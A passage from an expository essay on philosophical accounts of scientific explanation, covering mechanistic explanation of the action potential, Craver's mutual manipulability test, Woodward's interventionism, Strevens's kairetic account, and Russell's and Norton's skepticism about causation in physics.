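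Describing the phenomenon accurately came first, and it ruled out an early proposal about the mechanism. In 1902 Julius Bernstein had suggested that when a nerve fires, its membrane briefly lets every kind of ion through, which should make the voltage rise to about zero and stop. In 1939 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley slid an electrode inside a squid's giant nerve fibre and found that the voltage went well above zero, so Bernstein's mechanism could not be right. New mechanists call a hypothesis like his a how-possibly model, meaning that it describes parts that could produce roughly the right behaviour, whether or not they actually do.

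The next step was to decompose the spike into separate currents. In 1949 Hodgkin and Bernard Katz found that the spike shrank when they removed sodium from the surrounding seawater. Hodgkin and Huxley then held the membrane at a chosen voltage electronically, which let them measure the sodium and potassium currents separately. In 1952 they recombined the two currents mathematically, and their equations gave a spike of the right shape travelling at about 19 metres a second, compared with a measured 21.

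Localisation came last in this case. Hodgkin and Huxley knew how the conductances changed but not what in the membrane changed them, and philosophers still argue about how much their model explained without that knowledge. In the 1960s researchers found that tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, blocks the sodium current but not the potassium current, while another chemical does the reverse. This suggested that the two currents pass through separate structures, and experimenters later recorded the current through single channels.

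New mechanists accept that localisation does not always succeed. An operation may be spread over many parts, or one part may contribute to several operations. Bechtel and Richardson treated the assumption that each operation has its own place as a working rule that scientists sometimes have to give up as they learn more.

### How levels nest

A part of a mechanism often has a mechanism of its own. When someone touches the worm's head, sensory neurons pass a signal through a network of other neurons to the motor neurons and muscles that move the worm backwards. Each neuron's signalling depends on channels in its membrane, and a channel's opening depends on the movement of charged pieces of protein within it. Scientists add a level each time they take a component's activity as the next thing to explain.

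In Craver's definition, one thing is at a lower level than another if and only if it is a working part of it. Size does not determine level, though a part can't be larger than the whole. Levels are also local to a mechanism, so asking whether a valve in the heart is at a higher or lower level than a sodium channel in the brain makes no sense unless both contribute to the same mechanism. This differs from an older picture of science as a stack, with physics at the bottom and the social sciences at the top.

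Herbert Simon gave a reason to expect nesting in living things. He imagined two watchmakers who are often interrupted by the telephone. One builds stable sub-assemblies and loses only a little work each time, while the other has to start again. Evolution should likewise favour systems that Simon called nearly decomposable, in which the parts of a component interact more strongly with one another than with anything outside it. Critics reply that real systems do not divide so neatly into levels. The disagreement is partly one of degree, since some systems are closer to decomposable than others.

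### Testing whether a part belongs

A body contains countless parts that do something or other while a nerve fires. Salmon's theory could not separate the chalk on the cue ball from its momentum, and a theory of inner workings faces the same problem with parts. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007) Craver proposed the mutual manipulability test. A component's activity is relevant to what the whole does if three conditions hold:

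- the component is a part of the whole;
- one can change what the whole does by intervening on the component;
- one can change what the component does by intervening on what the whole does.

An intervention, in the sense Craver took from Woodward, changes one thing in such a way that any effect on the outcome comes through that thing. Sodium channels seem to qualify easily as parts of the mechanism that produces a neuron's spike. Blocking them with tetrodotoxin makes the spike disappear, and when an experimenter makes the neuron fire, the channels open.

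Each of the two directions excludes a different kind of factor that is not part of the mechanism. Stopping someone's heart will stop her doing a crossword, but giving her a crossword hardly changes what her heart does, so the heart is a background condition. Blood flow to the active parts of the brain rises while people work on a task, but Craver argued that this rise is not part of the mechanism because preventing it would not stop anyone performing the task.

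He also held that a part is irrelevant if manipulation fails in both directions. That leaves open the mixed cases, where manipulation works in only one direction. His blood-flow example is one of these, so he was sometimes stricter than his own wording. Another is the pump that keeps sodium out of nerve cells and potassium in. Frequent firing makes a neuron's pumps work harder, but blocking the pumps does not prevent the next spike. It would eventually prevent firing, as the differences in concentration ran down. Whether the pump belongs to the mechanism therefore depends on whether one is explaining a single spike or a nerve's ability to keep firing.

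### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

A more serious objection concerns the third condition. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its parts, even in principle. Their example is the *Mimosa* plant, which folds its leaves when touched. Potassium ions leave cells at the base of the leaf, the pressure in those cells drops, and the tissue collapses.

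Touching the plant is a common cause of the folding and the change in the cells, as a drop in air pressure is a common cause of the barometer reading and the storm. The folding cannot change unless something in the cells changes too, and most mechanists agree that a whole does not cause its own parts to act, so the touch must reach the cells by a causal route that does not run through the folding. The touch therefore isn't an intervention on the folding that changes the cells, although it looks like one, because such an intervention would have to affect the cells through the folding. The same is true of anything else that makes the plant fold, so if a component has to meet Craver's third condition, no mechanism has any components.

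One solution is to say that wholes and parts cause each other. Bert Leuridan defends this view, arguing that anyone who accepts Woodward's account of causation is already committed to it. But it implies a great many causal loops in which cause and effect happen at the same time. It also conflicts with an old principle, which David Lewis defended, that a cause must be distinct from its effect. For example, speaking a whole sentence does not cause someone to speak the first half of it.

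Woodward instead relaxed the definition of an intervention, so that an intervention on the whole may also change the parts on which the whole depends. Baumgartner and Gebharter answer that such a change then counts as an intervention, but the accompanying definition of causation again makes part and whole causes of each other. They therefore add the requirement that a cause must be able to change before its effect does, which prevents a whole and the parts that act along with it from counting as causes of each other.

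That makes the test consistent but weakens it as evidence. Every way of changing the whole is now "fat-handed", meaning that it also changes the parts by another route, so the two would vary together even if one did not make up the other. Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest that scientists should keep looking for a way to change the whole without changing any of its supposed components. If they never find one, the best explanation is that the components make up the whole. Baumgartner and Casini develop this into a full theory in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*. It seems right, though a failed search is never conclusive.

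Craver, Glennan and Povich respond that Craver offered his test as a guide to evidence, and that critics mistook it for an account of what makes something a component. They now describe a phenomenon as a process that leads from an input to an output, such as from the tap on the worm's head to its moving backwards. On this view, an experimenter who "intervenes on the whole" only supplies the input and watches the part. The input comes before both the whole and its parts, so no one has to change the whole without changing its parts.

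For the action potential, the revised test requires three results. Blocking the sodium channels while stimulating the neuron should prevent or change the spike. Opening the channels without the usual stimulus should produce a spike. Stimulating the neuron normally should open the channels. A matching condition adds that the forced or blocked openings must be of the same kind and size as those that occur normally. Otherwise, an abnormally large change to an irrelevant part could make it look like a component. On the new account, these results are evidence that the channels lie causally between input and output. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, had already proposed a similar idea.

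The revised test gives only a sufficient condition for being a component. Removing one kidney may not affect how well the body regulates its fluids, because the other compensates, yet both kidneys are components. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that a test of this kind can never show that a part does *not* belong, although Craver's original proposal was meant to separate components from everything else. They also complain that the revised test makes a component just an ordinary link in a causal chain. Tapping the worm changes the input, but changing the phenomenon itself, the relation between taps and movements, would require rewiring the worm's nervous system.

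The complaint about causal chains is accurate, but a causal realist can accept it and give up only the claim that constitutive explanation rests on a special non-causal relation. The inability to rule parts out matters more, because a test that can only confirm that a part belongs cannot show whether an explanation has included too much.

### Three views of causation inside a mechanism

All these definitions describe parts as producing, interacting or making a difference, so they need some account of causation. Few new mechanists adopted Salmon and Dowe's conserved-quantity theory. Biologists rarely mention such quantities, and many biological causes work by removing an obstacle. When a sodium channel opens, for example, it only unblocks the ions' path, and differences in concentration and voltage drive them through.

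Machamer, Darden and Craver, and later James Bogen, instead described causation in terms of activities. They followed Elizabeth Anscombe, who doubted that "cause" names a single relation behind verbs such as "push" and "burn". On this view there are many specific ways of bringing something about, such as attracting, repelling and bonding, and the sciences have to find out what they are. This stays close to how biologists write. But Stathis Psillos objected that it leaves unclear what makes something an activity rather than a mere correlation. Woodward objected that it does not settle which activities matter to the outcome. For example, chalk sticking to a cue ball is an activity, even if it makes no difference to where the ball goes.

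By 2007 Craver had turned to Woodward's view, which is roughly that one part is a cause of another's behaviour if intervening on the first would change that behaviour. This gives a direct test of relevance and has no difficulty with causes that work by removing an obstacle. Bogen and Machamer disliked it because it explains what a mechanism actually did in terms of interventions that perhaps nobody ever made. The same discomfort led Salmon to try to do without counterfactuals.

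Glennan explained causation in terms of mechanisms, rather than the other way round. On his account, a raised voltage causes the sodium channels to open because a mechanism links the two, in which positively charged segments of the protein shift and pull the gate open. He suggested that mechanisms are the hidden connection between cause and effect that Hume could not find.

Glennan's account may be circular, because it explains causation through mechanisms, and a mechanism consists of parts that interact, which is itself a causal notion. Glennan replies that other theories have the same fault, including Woodward's, since an intervention is a kind of cause. He adds that at every level above the most basic, a mechanism does show how the cause brings about its effect. This is fair for the sodium channel, but it moves the question down a level, to why the charged segments shift. They shift because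 an electric field exerts a force on them, and there may be no further mechanism behind that. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, either there are lower and lower levels of mechanism without end, or the mechanisms end in causal relations that Glennan's theory does not cover. His view is therefore more convincing as an account of how higher-level causes work than of what causation is.

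### Pathways, cascades and a word of praise

Bechtel and Abrahamsen claimed only that in *many* cases in the life sciences, and perhaps elsewhere, explaining something means finding its mechanism. Others have been less cautious, and looser definitions of "mechanism" make it easier to count every causal explanation as mechanistic.

The philosopher Lauren Ross argues that biologists distinguish mechanisms from pathways. They usually call something a mechanism when they have taken a system apart and described in some detail how its parts work together, as one might with an engine. They use "pathway", as in "metabolic pathway", for the route something takes through a system, like a route on a road map. A good description of a pathway shows *that* each step leads to the next and deliberately leaves out *how*. Ross makes a similar case for cascades, and others have made it for networks, where the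 pattern of connections may matter more than what the connected things are made of. Pathways, cascades and networks can all be causal without being mechanisms in the engine-like sense.

Scientists in many fields use "mechanism" as a general term of approval, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which questions whether natural selection, or a personality trait that supposedly leads to drug abuse, has enough in common with the action potential for one account to fit them all. Physicists also speak of the Higgs mechanism, and economists of mechanism design. Defenders can at least point out that even the minimal definition excludes correlations, jigsaw puzzles, mathematical proofs and the periodic table.

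Michael Silberstein presents the problem as a dilemma about the brain. If a mechanism must divide into parts with their own locations and functions, much of the brain is not a mechanism, because the behaviour of its large networks does not depend closely on the details of particular cells. Dropping that requirement leaves little to distinguish a mechanism from any other system that changes over time.

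Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, thinks that disputes like these last because people confuse three things: mechanisms in the world, the models that represent them, and explanations, which are answers to why-questions. Silberstein treats decomposition and localisation as features of a system, but they are methods scientists use to study it. The mechanists who deny that mechanisms are machines are talking about what nature contains, while Ross is talking about how biologists use a concept when they explain, so both could be right. Hochstein says much the same of the dispute between the ontic conception, on which an explanation is the mechanism itself, and the epistemic conception, on which it is a representation of one. Craver, the best-known defender of the ontic conception, already separates mechanisms from texts about them and from acts of explaining, so on Hochstein's reading the dispute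 is largely about which of these should be called an explanation.

Hochstein is right that separating them resolves part of the disagreement. The separation also shows why pathways and mechanisms need not compete. We can answer a question by citing a metabolic pathway without explaining how its steps work, but to know when the pathway will break down in a given organism, we usually have to know what carries out the steps.

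Hochstein answers the triviality objection by arguing that almost everything is a dynamical system too, yet dynamical explanations are not empty, because only some equations describe a given system correctly. The same holds if everything is a mechanism. A chemist who shows how opium's molecules act on the nervous system has explained something that "opium causes sleep" did not, however widely one applies the word "mechanism". But this defence has a drawback that Hochstein does not dwell on. If everything is a mechanism, saying that a brain or a computer program has one is uninformative, and the explanation has to come from the particular account of which parts do what.

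## Woodward and Strevens on what makes a difference

Salmon's account of causal processes included the chalk on the cue ball as well as the ball's momentum, and the new mechanists' revised test can show that a part belongs to a mechanism but not that it doesn't. James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), and Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), make relevance central. Both hold that a causal explanation must cite what mattered to the outcome and may leave out most of what happened. To decide whether a factor mattered, Woodward asks whether the outcome would change if someone changed the factor, while Strevens asks whether the outcome still follows after one deletes the factor from a full causal derivation.

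### Interventions

Woodward's account develops the old idea that causes are things one can use to change their effects. In 1993 Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains why freedom is the wrong requirement. An experimenter may freely choose where to set a barometer's needle, but if she bases her choice on the actual air pressure, the needle will still match the storms. A doctor may freely give patients a useless drug, and they may recover because being treated helps them.

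Woodward therefore dropped the agent and listed the conditions that a change must meet, whoever or whatever makes it. An intervention I on a variable C, with respect to an outcome E, meets these four:

- I alone fixes the value of C, so that C's usual causes no longer affect it.
- I does not affect E by any route that bypasses C.
- Nothing that causes I affects E by a route that bypasses C.
- I leaves E's other causes as they were, apart from any that lie between C and E.

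Handing out the useless drug is not an intervention on whether patients swallow it, because the doctor's attention helps them whether or not they swallow it. The experimenter's choice is not an intervention on the barometer needle, because the air pressure influences both her choice and the storm. If she set the needle by tossing a coin, its position would no longer correlate with the storms.

On Woodward's account, C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E's values.

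The lender's toy network shows why the conditions matter. An applicant with an income of 4 and debts of 3 scores −0.5. Cutting the debts to 2 raises the score to 4.5, but it changes both neurons, taking B from 1 to 0 and A from 1 to 2. To intervene on B alone, one has to overwrite its activation with 0 and leave A at 1, which gives a score of 2 × 1 − 3 × 0 + 0.5 = 2.5. Of the five-point rise, then, three points come from the change in B and two from the change in A.

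An intervention need not involve people, and scientists speak of a "natural experiment" when an accident of nature meets the conditions. Cases where nothing could meet them are harder. The Moon's gravity causes the tides, but any real process that shifted the Moon, such as another massive body passing by, would probably pull on the seas as well. Woodward replies that an intervention is "possible" in his sense as long as a well-supported theory lets us work out what would happen, as Newton's does here. The computer scientist Judea Pearl only supposes that the variable takes a new value while everything else works as before. Alexander Reutlinger, whose criticism appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, argues that a supposition like Pearl's is enough and that Woodward's conditions are unnecessary. That may be right for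 the tides, where we already have the theory, but someone who doesn't yet know whether a drug works needs the conditions because they describe a good test.

### Invariance and what-if questions

In Woodward's account, an explanation of an outcome contains a generalisation and a statement of the initial conditions, from which the outcome follows. This is close to Hempel's account, but Woodward adds that the generalisation must also let us answer correctly what he calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions, which ask how the outcome would have differed if the initial conditions had been different.

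Take a steel spring that obeys Hooke's law, F = −kX, where X is how far someone has stretched it, F is the force with which it pulls back (hence the minus sign), and k is its stiffness. Suppose k is 200 newtons per metre. An explanation of why the spring is pulling with a force of 10 newtons looks like this:

> F = −200X (generalisation)  
> X = 0.05 metres (initial condition)  
> Therefore F = −10 newtons

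The same equation shows that the spring would have pulled with 4 newtons if someone had stretched it by 2 centimetres, and with 16 newtons at 8 centimetres. Repainting the spring would have made no difference to the force, so its colour does not belong in the explanation.

Now suppose the steel starts to deform once the stretch passes 10 centimetres. At 15 centimetres the equation gives 30 newtons, but the damaged spring pulls with less force, and if stretched far enough it snaps and exerts none. In Woodward's term, the generalisation is invariant under interventions that stretch the spring by up to 10 centimetres, but not under larger ones. The equation still explains the force at 5 centimetres even though it fails at 15.

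Woodward uses invariance to avoid the problem of defining a law, which Hempel could not solve. Hempel's statement about the bald school board is not invariant, since joining the board would not make anyone bald. Newton's law of gravitation holds under a far wider range of interventions than Hooke's law, yet it too fails where the effects of general relativity become large. Invariance therefore comes in degrees, and Woodward (2000) argues that most explanatory generalisations in sciences such as biology and economics fall between accidents and laws. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of an equation that relates a plant's height to the amounts of water and fertiliser it receives. The equation is not a law of nature, but it explains the plant's height provided that it correctly predicts roughly how much taller the plant would have grown with more of either.

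On this view, an explanation is deeper when it lets us answer more what-if questions about the same outcome. Galileo's law gives the speed of a falling stone from the time it has been falling. Newton's theory also gives the speed the stone would have if the Earth were heavier or the stone started from much higher up. An explanation doesn't become deeper just by covering more cases. Joining Galileo's law to Boyle's law produces a statement that applies to both stones and gases, but we can't learn anything from it about a gas's pressure that we couldn't learn from Boyle's law alone.

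Woodward's requirement also handles the cases that were problems for Hempel's and Salmon's accounts. Jones would still not have become pregnant if he had stopped taking the pills. Moving the barometer's needle by hand would not cause a storm, and lengthening the shadow with a lower lamp would not lengthen the flagpole. The chalk in Hitchcock's example is irrelevant too, because wiping it off would not change the eight ball's path, whereas a softer shot would. Absences count as causes without special treatment, since watering the plant would have saved it. But the postman's failure to water it then also counts as a cause, as it did under Dowe's definition.

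### Structural causal models

Most systems have multiple causes that affect each other. Pearl and others represent these systems with structural causal models, which consist of variables and an equation for each variable that depends on others. Each equation describes a causal relation that one can disrupt without changing the rest.

Suppose S is the average hours of sunshine a day, T is how many degrees warmer a greenhouse is than the air outside, and Y is its weekly yield of tomatoes in kilograms. Leaving out other influences, a model might be:

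> T = 2S  
> Y = S + 3T

With 5 hours of sunshine, T is 10 and Y is 35. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value. If the grower installs a heater that holds the greenhouse at 20 degrees above the outside air, T = 20 replaces T = 2S. The second equation doesn't change, so the yield becomes 5 + 60 = 65.

Seeing that T is 20 is different from setting it to 20. In a greenhouse without a heater, seeing that T is 20 would mean 10 hours of sunshine and therefore a yield of 70. Pearl writes do(T = 20) for the intervention, to distinguish doing from seeing. The same distinction explains why a barometer is useful for forecasting the weather but useless for controlling it.

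A rival model keeps T = 2S but replaces the second equation with Y = 7S, so that warmth has no effect on the tomatoes. Without a heater, the two models agree about every week the grower could ever observe. They disagree about what the heater will do, because the rival predicts that the yield will stay at 35. In Woodward's view, the correct model is whichever one gets such interventions right. (Causal abstraction, which compares an algorithm with a network, also relies on matching interventions.)

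With models like these, we can also distinguish senses of "cause" that people conflate in ordinary speech. Suppose strong sun scorches the plants, so that Y = 40 + 3T − 6S. Since T = 2S, the extra warmth exactly offsets the scorching, so the yield is 40 however sunny it is, and sunshine has no total effect on it. But sunshine is still a direct cause of the yield, because if the grower holds T at 10 by opening vents, each extra hour of sun reduces the yield by six kilograms.

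Holding other variables fixed also helps with backup causes, such as the baseball that was about to break a window when a bullet broke it first. Hall (2006), in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen*", gives equations for a small system of idealised neurons that has the same structure. Let each variable be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, with C for the shot, A for the throw, D for the bullet hitting the pane, B for the ball hitting an unbroken pane, and W for the window breaking:

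> D = C  
> B = A(1 − C)  
> W = B + D − BD

In fact A and C are both 1, so D is 1, B is 0 and W is 1. Setting C to 0 leaves W at 1, because the ball now gets through. But if we hold B at 0, its actual value, setting C to 0 makes W 0, so the shot is a cause. No similar change to the throw affects W. Geneticists reason the same way when a second gene takes over the function of a disabled one. They hold the backup gene inactive and then vary the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such treatments handle many, but not all, of the standard puzzles about backups.

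### Is Woodward's account circular, and is it realist?

Woodward defines causation in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causation. He accepts this circularity but denies that it is harmful. To establish that a coin toss is an intervention on a barometer's needle, one has to know that the coin moves the needle and does not affect the weather in some other way, but not whether the needle affects the weather. If one had to know that already, nobody could learn about causes by experiment. The account also implies that failing to water a plant can cause its death, which Dowe denied.

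This is a good defence of the account as a guide to finding causes, but Woodward gives up on defining causation in non-causal terms, since every experiment relies on assumptions about other causal facts. Hall thinks he gave up too soon. Building on a proposal by Tim Maudlin, Hall suggests a way to determine what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown a rock at a window. We take the complete physical state of the world at the moment of the throw, change it only where Suzy is, so that she stands idle, and use the laws of physics to work out what follows. If the window stays whole, it is true that it would not have broken without her throw. This method requires laws and states but no prior notion of cause, and Hall uses it to say what makes a structural equation true.

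Some critics ask what in the world makes claims about interventions true, such as the powers of things or the laws of nature. Woodward answers that an ordinary scientific explanation is enough. The theory of gravity, for example, explains why a bottle would fall if someone let go of it, and he thinks no further philosophical explanation is needed.

Woodward's account is realist in the mild sense that causal facts don't depend on what anyone thinks. Hall describes these causal relations as "perfectly objective dependency relationships". People developed a concept for these relations, and not for others, because they want to change things. Woodward does not try to meet Chakravartty's stricter test, which requires causation to involve some form of necessity.

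Strevens argued that even the mild sense is in danger, because Woodward had defined some kinds of cause relative to a chosen set of variables. In the greenhouse where warmth and scorching cancel, a model with only sunshine and yield does not show that sunshine matters, but a model that adds temperature does. *Interventionism Defended* reports Strevens's charge that this makes causal facts relative to a person's perspective. Woodward replied, roughly, that sunshine is a cause without qualification if at least one set of variables correctly represents it as one. That seems to answer the charge, because a grower who leaves out temperature overlooks a causal fact without making it false.

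Another objection, from Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake, is that a more detailed description will always answer more what-if questions, so Woodward seems committed to preferring the most detailed explanation available. Woodward disputes this, but unlike Strevens, he offers no fixed procedure for removing detail.

### The kairetic procedure

Strevens calls his account "kairetic", after the Greek *kairos*, a decisive point. It begins with what he calls causal influence, the kind of dependence found in fundamental physics, and he is willing to let Dowe, Woodward or others say what that consists in. Influence is everywhere, so it explains little by itself. The men who murdered Rasputin poisoned and shot him before he drowned. Everything they did had some influence on exactly how he died, but not all of it explains why he died. Strevens therefore filters the influences. For a window that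 someone breaks with a baseball, the steps are these:

1. Write down true premises that entail the breaking, in an order that follows the causes. At first these include everything: the ball's exact speed and path, the maker's stamp on the leather, the movements of the air, the slight pull of the Moon.
2. Delete any premise that the conclusion does not need. The stamp and the Moon go, because it still follows that the window breaks.
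3. Weaken the premises that remain. If the ball struck with a momentum of 4.1 kilogram-metres per second, and anything above 1 would have broken this pane, "4.1" becomes "more than 1".
4. Stop weakening when the premises would start to cover processes that are physically unlike one another.

The factors that are left made a difference to the outcome, and together they explain it. Which factors are left depends on what one wants to explain. To explain why the window broke into exactly seventeen pieces, one has to put back the precise speed and angle. Strevens describes this as the contrast between how a thing happens and whether it happens.

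Like Woodward's test, Strevens's implies that taking the pills made no difference to whether John Jones became pregnant. Woodward asks what would have happened if Jones had not taken them, whereas Strevens deletes the statement that Jones took them and observes that the remaining premises, which include Jones's being a man, still entail that he does not become pregnant.

Without the last step, the procedure would weaken premises too much. A sonic boom can also break a window, so one could weaken the premise about the ball to "either a ball hit the pane hard enough or a sonic boom did". The breaking would still follow, but the either-or statement explains it less well than the one about the ball. To prevent this, Strevens adds a requirement he calls cohesion. The processes that a premise covers must be neighbours in the space of possibilities that fundamental physics describes, so that one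 could pass from any of them to any other by small changes without leaving the set. Balls of slightly different weight and speed form such a set, but balls and sonic booms together do not. According to the review of *Depth* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Strevens looks for the model with the best combination of generality, cohesion and accuracy.

### Black boxes and convenient falsehoods

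Scientists often leave part of a causal story unexplained on purpose. Strevens says they put that part into a framework, a set of background facts that the explanation takes as given. Suppose a man swallows poison and survives because he takes an antidote. The antidote makes no difference to the survival of someone who hasn't been poisoned, so it explains his survival only if the explanation takes the poisoning as given. In the same way, an investigator who says that a cigarette started a fire takes the presence of oxygen as given.

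A framework can also contain a black box, a part described only by what it does. Someone who explains the refused loan by saying that neuron B pulled down the score has treated the chip as a black box. Chips of very different designs could run the same network, so an explanation that had to cover all their workings might not be cohesive. The framework leaves those workings out. Strevens accepts such explanations, but he adds that one can always deepen them by opening the box, and that a complete, "standalone" explanation has no unopened boxes. On his account, full understanding requires tracing the laws down to the physics beneath them, but not tracing the causes further back in time.

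The procedure also explains how false assumptions can be part of good explanations. Physicists can derive the gas law by falsely assuming that molecules collide only with the walls, never with each other. For Strevens, a causal explanation can include this assumption because collisions between molecules, unlike collisions with the walls, make no difference to whether the pressure halves when the volume doubles. Including it also conveys, correctly, that the omitted collisions don't matter. This answers much of Woodward's old objection that Salmon's account seemed to require tracing every collision to explain a gas's pressure.

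It works less well for factors that matter slightly. Strevens allows an explanation of Mars's orbit to ignore the other planets, even though their pull affects its exact path, to make the account simpler and more general. He says that the omitted planets contribute nothing to our understanding of the orbit. Potochnik, in *Explanation and Understanding*, points out that astronomers sometimes want to know about those small pulls. She suggests putting the other planets in the framework when the question is about the Sun's influence, and the Sun in the framework when the question is about theirs. Her approach fits astronomers' practice better and avoids calling a real difference-maker irrelevant.

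### Which processes are alike?

Backups are a problem for Strevens too. Hall (2012), in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, uses idealised neurons to show this, but the same problem arises with the baseball and the bullet. Three premises entail that the window breaks: someone threw the ball at it, nothing could stop the ball reaching an unbroken pane except a bullet that would itself break the pane, and the usual laws hold. Without the premise about the throw, the others don't entail this. The approaching ball may also stir the air enough to influence how the pieces fly. The ball therefore seems to pass the deletion test, although the bullet broke the window.

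Strevens could object that this derivation does not follow the actual causal process. Hall answers that Strevens's definitions are supposed to determine which process that was, and that nothing in them excludes the ball. Hall would begin with similarity instead. The sequence from the shot to the breaking closely resembles many other cases of things breaking windows, whereas the sequence from the throw does not.

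Much then depends on judgments of likeness, which are already hard to defend in Strevens's theory. If Billy's rock breaks a bottle an instant before Suzy's arrives, Strevens seems to need to count the two processes as unlike, even if the rocks have the same mass and follow nearly the same path. Yet he treats aircraft wings of different materials and flexibility as alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says these verdicts need a principled basis, though it does not call them wrong. Physics can measure how far apart two states are in some respect, but it's not obvious that it also determines how far apart they can be and still count as alike.

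Hall also shows that comparing starting conditions does not help, so the similarity has to hold between whole processes. Two throws may differ only slightly at the start, yet one projectile hits the window while the other just misses it and breaks it with a sonic boom.

Hall suggests that the standard comes from our need to organise what we know, and illustrates this with a list of numbers that begins 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, 5. The list looks disordered until someone writes it in rows of four, which puts the odd numbers, the powers of two, the Fibonacci numbers and the primes in separate columns. The reader then understands the list without having learned any new member of it. Hall proposes that processes likewise count as alike when grouping them yields causal generalisations that are informative, unified and widely true.

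This is more plausible than leaving the matter to physics, but a causal realist who accepts it has to concede that the line between one kind of cause and another, and therefore which explanation is best, depends partly on what helps a thinker to organise information. Whatever anyone thought, the influences would still exist, and some groupings would still support more true generalisations than others.

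### Predators and prey

Potochnik's main argument against Strevens concerns equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s for a population of N prey and P predators. With invented numbers, they might read:

> yearly change in prey = 0.6N − 0.02NP  
> yearly change in predators = 0.001NP − 0.3P

Prey multiply on their own and die when predators meet them. Predators multiply by eating prey and otherwise die off. The populations hold steady at 30 predators and 300 prey. Suppose trappers remove both species at a rate of 0.1 a year. The prey's growth rate falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and the predators' death rate rises from 0.3 to 0.4, so the steady numbers become 25 predators and 400 prey. The equations show why trapping both species leaves more prey, a result few people would guess.

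The equations apply to lions and zebras as well as to spiders and flies. A lion's chase and a spider's web have little in common physically, so an explanation that covers both is not cohesive. Strevens can allow such an explanation only within a framework that takes as given that one population eats the other. He ranks it below an explanation that describes how the predators in a particular place catch their prey.

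Potochnik finds no sign that scientists share this ranking. Biologists constantly explain things by fitness, camouflage or cooperation, which also take physically varied forms, and they seldom try to replace these terms with physics. Many of Strevens's own examples depend on frameworks. He introduced cohesion to exclude either-or explanations, and Potochnik thinks frameworks could exclude them without any ranking. Strevens also prefers to explain sodium's reaction with water by saying that sodium is an alkali metal and that alkali metals hold their outer electrons loosely, because this cites a more general pattern than one about sodium alone. Potochnik uses this view against him, since the predator-prey equations also reveal a general pattern.

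Strevens had justified the ranking in *Depth* by saying that he could not see how to state a requirement that rules out either-or explanations but allows black boxes in an explanation that stands on its own. He can also say that his theory is partly about how scientists ought to judge explanations, so their habits do not settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives him some support, saying that when very different systems obey the same generalisation, we naturally want to know why, and that an explanation is incomplete if it leaves the agreement looking like a coincidence.

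Potochnik is right that ecologists lose nothing by ignoring physics when they explain why trapping increased the number of prey. Describing how lions hunt would not improve that explanation, and would make it harder to see that it also applies to spiders. Strevens is right that we still need to explain why lions and spiders fit the same equations, though the answer need not come from fundamental physics. They fit the same equations because, in both cases, kills increase with encounters, and encounters increase with the size of each population.

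## The case against causal accounts of explanation

Woodward and Strevens disagree about which causes belong in an explanation, but both assume that there are causal facts. Bertrand Russell and John Norton doubt that fundamental physics contains any. Other critics accept that talk of causes is useful but deny that reporting causes is what makes an answer an explanation.

### Physics without causes

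Russell argued in a 1913 essay, reprinted in *Mysticism and Logic and Other Essays*, that physics no longer looks for causes because there are none. He wrote that the "law of causality" survives, "like the monarchy, only because it is erroneously supposed to do no harm".

Russell argued against the principle that the same cause always has the same effect. Someone who puts a penny in a ticket machine expects a ticket, but an earthquake may wreck the machine first, so the penny alone doesn't guarantee the ticket. One can add to the cause the absence of earthquakes and of everything else that might interfere. But a cause full enough to guarantee the effect includes the whole surroundings, which will almost certainly never occur again, and a law about something that happens only once is useless to science.

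Physics uses equations instead of causes. Russell found nothing to call a cause or an effect in the motions of bodies that attract one another, but "merely a formula". If someone throws a ball straight up at 20 metres a second, and gravity slows it by 10 metres a second every second, then after one second it is 15 metres up and rising at 10 metres a second. A person who knows only this later state can use the same law to work out that the ball was at ground level a second earlier, moving at 20 metres a second. The earlier and later states each determine the other, whereas causes are supposed to work in one direction.

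Russell later changed his mind. In 1927 he said that all science rests on "induction and causality", as quoted in Frisch (2020), *Notes to Causation in Physics*. But most philosophers of physics still agree with his earlier view, according to *Causal Reasoning in Physics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

*Causation as Folk Science* (Norton 2003) poses a dilemma. Either calling a science causal restricts what it can claim about the world, or it doesn't. If it doesn't, Norton argues, the label is honorific and adds nothing to the science's content. If it does, there should be some principle of causality that every science obeys, and Norton argues that all the candidates have failed. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, yet by the nineteenth century physicists had grudgingly accepted that gravity did so. Philosophers then reduced causation to determinism,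 which quantum theory overturned. A radium-221 atom, for example, has a one in two chance of decaying in the next 30 seconds, and nothing in its present state settles whether it will.

Many philosophers now say that causes need only change the probabilities of their effects. Norton's answer is a system in ordinary Newtonian mechanics that does not even supply probabilities. A point of unit mass sits at the top of a frictionless dome. At a distance r from the top, measured along the surface, the dome has dropped by (2/3g)r^(3/2), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The force pushing the mass outwards is then √r, so Newton's second law gives

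> d²r/dt² = √r

One solution is that r stays at zero for ever. But for any time T, there is another:

> r = 0 until time T  
> r = (t − T)⁴/144 after time T

Differentiating the second line twice gives (t − T)²/12, which is the square root of (t − T)⁴/144, as the law requires. So the mass can sit still for any length of time and then slide off in any direction, although nothing has disturbed it. The theory also gives no probability for when it will move. The seconds can't all be equally likely, because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to one.

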